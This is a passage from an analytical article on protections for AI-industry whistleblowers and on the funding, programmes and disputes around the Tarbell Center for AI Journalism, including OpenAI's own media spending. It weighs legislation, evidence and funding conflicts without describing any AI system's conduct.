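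On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the three researchers, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI had treated it as grounds for dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to answer by 13 November. The lawmakers added that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to a New York Times report they cited, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

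### What whistleblower law protects

Even if the researchers' account is right, they may have had little legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, pointed out that California law generally protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company. It does not protect disclosures "to private third parties or the press". Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, though he withheld judgement on the dismissals until more facts were known.

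SB 53, the AI safety law California passed in 2025, supports his point. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers, and from making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to investigate or act. It would not protect a researcher who emailed the same evidence to Redwood or a reporter.

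The law also covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem by accident might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that reduced the number of people the law protects. As Sayidali and colleagues note, a warning about a safety danger qualifies only if the harm could be "catastrophic", meaning it could kill or injure over 50 people or cause damage worth $1 billion. Reports that a company has broken SB 53 do not have to meet that test.

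In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would go further, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law and the likely harm fell well below California's threshold. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, as OpenAI's exit agreement did. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, supported the bill but warned that it could fail to protect contractors who test models and employees who report breaches of state AI law.

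The exit agreements probably helped make the case for such a law. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) reported that more than 20 public interest groups had urged Congress to pass the bill, citing NDAs and retaliation. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, sets out a House discussion draft from the same month that included its own section against retaliation. All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues published their article in August.

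Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers for a living, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the October dismissals showed the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. The facts of the case remain in dispute, but Grassley's bill would probably not have changed the outcome for the three researchers, because it is designed to protect reports made to the government or within the company. For the same reason, an employee who gave a reporter confidential documents like the ones Piper received would still depend mainly on the reporter to keep their name secret.

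## The case for funding AI journalism, and the objections

The Vox stories have become an argument for funding more such reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, trains reporters to cover AI, pays their salaries and gives grants to newsrooms. It is named after Ida Tarbell, whose reporting on Standard Oil in the early 1900s helped lead to the company's break-up. A Tarbell Center employee has cited the reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements as an example of what AI journalism can achieve.

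### Tarbell's programmes and money

Tarbell's main programme is a one-year fellowship, in which fellows take a three-month course and then spend nine months as reporters in a newsroom such as TIME, Bloomberg or the Guardian. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. In a fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center (2025) reported 25 placements so far and planned to take 20 fellows in 2026. It had supported more than 50 journalists in all, some through small grants for single stories.

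Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a news site and newsletter with a team of six. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, worked at The Economist and was later head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave 89% of it. That foundation was set up to manage the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks, gave $150,000, or less than 1%. The total includes $28,650 in small donations that Tarbell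 has since returned.

In October 2026 Tarbell pledged to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had planned only a $500,000 pilot. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reported that the first two grants were $250,000 for the Power and Influence team at NPR, the US public broadcaster, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show that the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR.

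### How reporting might make AI safer

In early 2025, a Tarbell employee writing in a personal capacity described four ways journalists can influence how AI develops. One way is to scrutinise proposed rules, as the news site Euractiv did while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The employee thought Euractiv's coverage had helped policymakers see why the act should include general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Another way is to expose risks. The technology site 404 Media reported that an AI platform was generating images that "could be categorized as child pornography", and a cloud computing company stopped working with the platform as a result.

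Journalists can also direct public attention. Ian Hogarth's Financial Times article on the "race to god-like AI" reportedly helped create the political will for Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the country's AI safety institute. Finally, journalists can investigate companies, and the employee cited Vox as an example.

The evidence behind these examples is uneven. The cloud company's decision is concrete and easy to trace to the reporting. Euractiv's influence on the AI Act is harder to establish, because many people lobbied over the law and the employee claimed only that Euractiv "may have" played a key role. Hogarth was an investor in AI companies rather than a reporter, and the British government later made him chair of the taskforce. His article may have carried weight partly because of who he was, which makes it a weak argument for training reporters.

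The employee also argued that too few people did this work, citing Hashim's estimate that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. If that was right, Tarbell's 16 fellows in 2025 nearly doubled the number of full-time AI reporters. The estimate is probably too low now. In August 2026, for example, TIME (2026) announced two new senior correspondents as it expanded its AI and technology coverage, and said it planned to publish its AI newsletter five days a week.

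Hashim has blamed the shortage mainly on money. In a podcast interview, he said that plenty of people could do good work on AI but news organisations could not afford to pay them (Filan 2025, *38.4*). He also thought that most journalists treated the beliefs of AI researchers as a curiosity. In his view, they would write a sympathetic profile of someone who expected AI to transform the world, then cover politics and the economy as if that person were certainly wrong.

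Hashim developed this second complaint in *The media reckons with AGI*, an essay for Nieman Lab, a site about the future of news. He compared AI to climate change. The NASA scientist James Hansen warned US senators about global warming in 1988, but for decades afterwards many journalists covered it as a debate with two equal sides. Hashim argued that this had delayed action, and feared that newsrooms were repeating the mistake by dismissing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a marketing stunt. He asked them to drop that assumption, expand their coverage and examine what a world with AGI could or should look like, including how the police and armed forces would use it.

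The comparison is imperfect because reporters who gave climate sceptics equal space were misrepresenting a scientific consensus, whereas Hashim was asking journalists to take seriously a forecast that he acknowledged could be wrong. But his requests don't depend on the comparison, since journalists can examine what would follow from a forecast without endorsing it.

Transformer's editors take a similar position. They believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and that such AI could pose serious risks. They don't claim to know how likely this is, but they want to help decision-makers "anticipate and steer" the effects.

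One reader of the Tarbell employee's argument objected that it would be a huge mistake to make support for AI journalism depend on believing in rapid AI progress. The employee accepted that sceptical coverage was legitimate, but thought too few articles gave the strongest arguments on both sides.

### Whether the Vox story supports fellowships

Piper had worked for Future Perfect, the Vox section that published the stories, since its early days in 2018, and was not a Tarbell fellow. Her story depended on the trust of former OpenAI employees and on her knowledge of how people at start-ups think about equity. A reporter on a nine-month placement has little time to earn that trust, and a source may be reluctant to risk their equity for someone who could leave when the placement ends.

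The story is therefore better evidence for keeping experienced specialists in their jobs than for training new ones. Fellowships may still produce specialists eventually. Celia Ford, a reporter at Transformer, was once a Future Perfect fellow. Tarbell reported in 2025 that 42% of its full-time fellowship alumni had taken journalism jobs at leading outlets, while others were freelancing, staying on at their host newsrooms with Tarbell funding or working outside journalism. That percentage can cover only a small number of people, because the 16 fellows of 2025 were just starting their placements.

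Future Perfect's history gives more support to philanthropic funding in general. The Rockefeller Foundation partly funded its launch, so outside money helped build the team that broke the story. Piper has since joined The Argument, a magazine that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner.

Tarbell's senior fellowships and newsroom grants are closer to this model than its original programme for beginners was. Still, about two thirds of the first $730,000 went to a talk show, *Machine Gods*. The show may do a lot to inform the public, but the same money could pay the salaries of about four senior fellows for a year of investigations.

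The best evidence for the fellowship itself is an October 2025 NBC News story in which Tarbell's fellow there reported that OpenAI had been making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The fellow had joined NBC only the month before, so a newcomer can sometimes do accountability reporting on a powerful company quickly. However, the sources were in a different position from Piper's, because a nonprofit in a public fight with OpenAI has good reason to talk about the threats it receives.

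There is broader evidence from other industries that reporting restrains companies. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) studied facilities of publicly listed US companies in places where a local newspaper had closed. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. Local economic conditions did not explain the result, although newspapers often close in places that are already struggling. The effect on behaviour may be larger than these figures, since some violations probably go unnoticed when there is no newspaper to report them.

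*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators often exposed the fraud, rather than investors, auditors or the SEC. The OpenAI case fits this pattern.

These findings apply only partly to AI labs. A town that loses its newspaper may lose most of its local reporting, whereas hundreds of journalists already write about OpenAI at least occasionally, so one more probably makes less difference. Both studies also concern conduct that broke the law. Much of what worries people about AI labs, such as hurried safety testing, may be legal, so a regulator might not follow up a story about it with a fine.

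Mowshowitz (2025) reviewed Tarbell for potential donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He wasn't sure that AI journalism needed more investment, or that people who wanted to do it needed fellowships. He wrote that there was more technology reporting every day and that he had no trouble finding material for his newsletter. But he also thought that journalism in general needed to improve, called Tarbell "pretty unique" and said he would be fine with giving it much more money. He has some connection to Tarbell's funding, having advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which passes Tallinn's donations to Tarbell.

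His doubt is more convincing for news than for investigations. A newsletter writer can find plenty to discuss in product launches, research papers and executives' posts. OpenAI was already one of the most covered companies in the world when its exit terms became public.

Extra money may also improve the quality of coverage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell after several of its reporters had interviewed him. In a review that Manifund reproduced, he wrote that they had read the papers they asked about, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. Another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, liked the reporters' work but worried that Tarbell was growing too fast and had not been very cost-effective. He said he had not done many calculations.

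### Disputes over who pays

Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC News about who paid for the reporting in the October story. Tarbell paid the fellow, and one of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. Crosson replied that Tarbell never directs coverage and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings".

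OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection from the start. But the complaint gave them no reason to think the story was wrong, and the institute's donation was a tiny part of Tarbell's income. People familiar with the arrangement at NBC also said fellows worked under the newsroom's own editors.

In late 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, reviewed the work of that year's fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It made the broader charge that donors linked to effective altruism were paying for stories that amplified their own concerns. Its examples included deepfakes, cheating, data centres' energy use and chatbots that encourage self-harm.

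Technology reporters commonly cover these subjects, and the Examiner did not compare the fellows with other journalists at the same outlets. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether Tarbell's money made the coverage more negative. The Examiner itself pointed to another possible cause, noting that negative headlines attract more readers.

Tarbell's funders also have a more awkward connection to Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. About 97% of Tarbell's money has come from Tallinn or from the foundation built on Moskovitz's fortune. A fellow who exposes wrongdoing at OpenAI may therefore be helping a competitor in which Tarbell's largest backers have had a financial interest. However, Tani credited the fellows with newsworthy scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which is evidence against a simple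 bias in Anthropic's favor.

Tarbell's main defence is that its donors have no say in what fellows write, and that the host newsroom decides what to publish. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories and requires reporters to disclose the connection when they write about a funder. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and the site takes no advertising. Reporters may not cover an AI company that employs their spouse. However, they don't have to disclose friendships, which in a field this small could easily affect whom they trust.

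Such rules keep donors from changing a story, but donors can still decide which subject gets more reporters. NBC announced major layoffs a month after taking on its Tarbell fellow, whose salary it did not have to pay. The American Press Institute advises newsrooms to have a review process for money tied to a particular beat, especially when the funder has an interest in related policy. Tarbell's fellowships fit that description. The Tarbell Center tells candidates in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". That is hard to reconcile with the employee's statement that journalism differs from advocacy and should start with questions.

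Tani, who edits Semafor's media coverage, suggested that editors should consider carefully before accepting reporters paid by a group with an ideological point of view, given how little the public trusts the media. Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier that year, then ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Disclosure would at least let readers judge for themselves. It can also help reporters. Jessica Huseman of the nonprofit news site Votebeat told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters who notice a strange story should be able to check whether a donor with an interest in it has just given a large sum. Tarbell publishes a list of its funders, but a reader of NBC or TIME is unlikely to look for it unless the article mentions Tarbell. In November 2026 the conservative commentator David Strom (2026), in *NYTimes*, made a similar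 complaint about The New York Times, accusing it of failing to disclose Anthropic funding behind its new AI opinion writer.

### What OpenAI spends on the media

OpenAI has put far more money into the media than Tarbell has. In April 2026 it bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, reportedly for "low hundreds of millions" of dollars (Semafor, *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem*, 2026). Even $100 million would be nearly four times everything Tarbell has received. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said the agreement protected the show's editorial independence and that the show would be more effective the more independent people believed it to be. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep its promise, but the reason may not hold if the hosts have a damaging story about the company.

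OpenAI also supports local news. It gave the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit newsrooms, $5 million in 2023 and promised another $5 million when it renewed the deal (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*). The two agreements also included $8 million in credits for AI products. OpenAI and Microsoft backed a separate $10 million programme for big-city newspapers (Nieman Lab, *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies*, 2024). In September 2026, OpenAI alone added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to that programme (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026).

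OpenAI has committed $28 million to these two organisations, excluding the 2024 programme it shared with Microsoft. That is slightly more than Tarbell's total income, though nearly half of the $28 million is in credits. The money mostly helps newsrooms use AI for work such as translation, fundraising and selling advertisements. It doesn't pay anyone to write about OpenAI, so it carries less risk of slanting a particular story than a fellowship does. But a newspaper that relies on OpenAI for cash and software may hesitate to investigate it, and readers would never know about a story an editor decided not to pursue. Axios, which receives OpenAI money for its local editions, disclosed this in its report and said it had editorial independence.

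Tarbell's donors are still not neutral, but these points weaken the argument that newsrooms should refuse their money. If an editor refused it, OpenAI would still have its talk show, and the newsroom would have fewer people to investigate AI companies.
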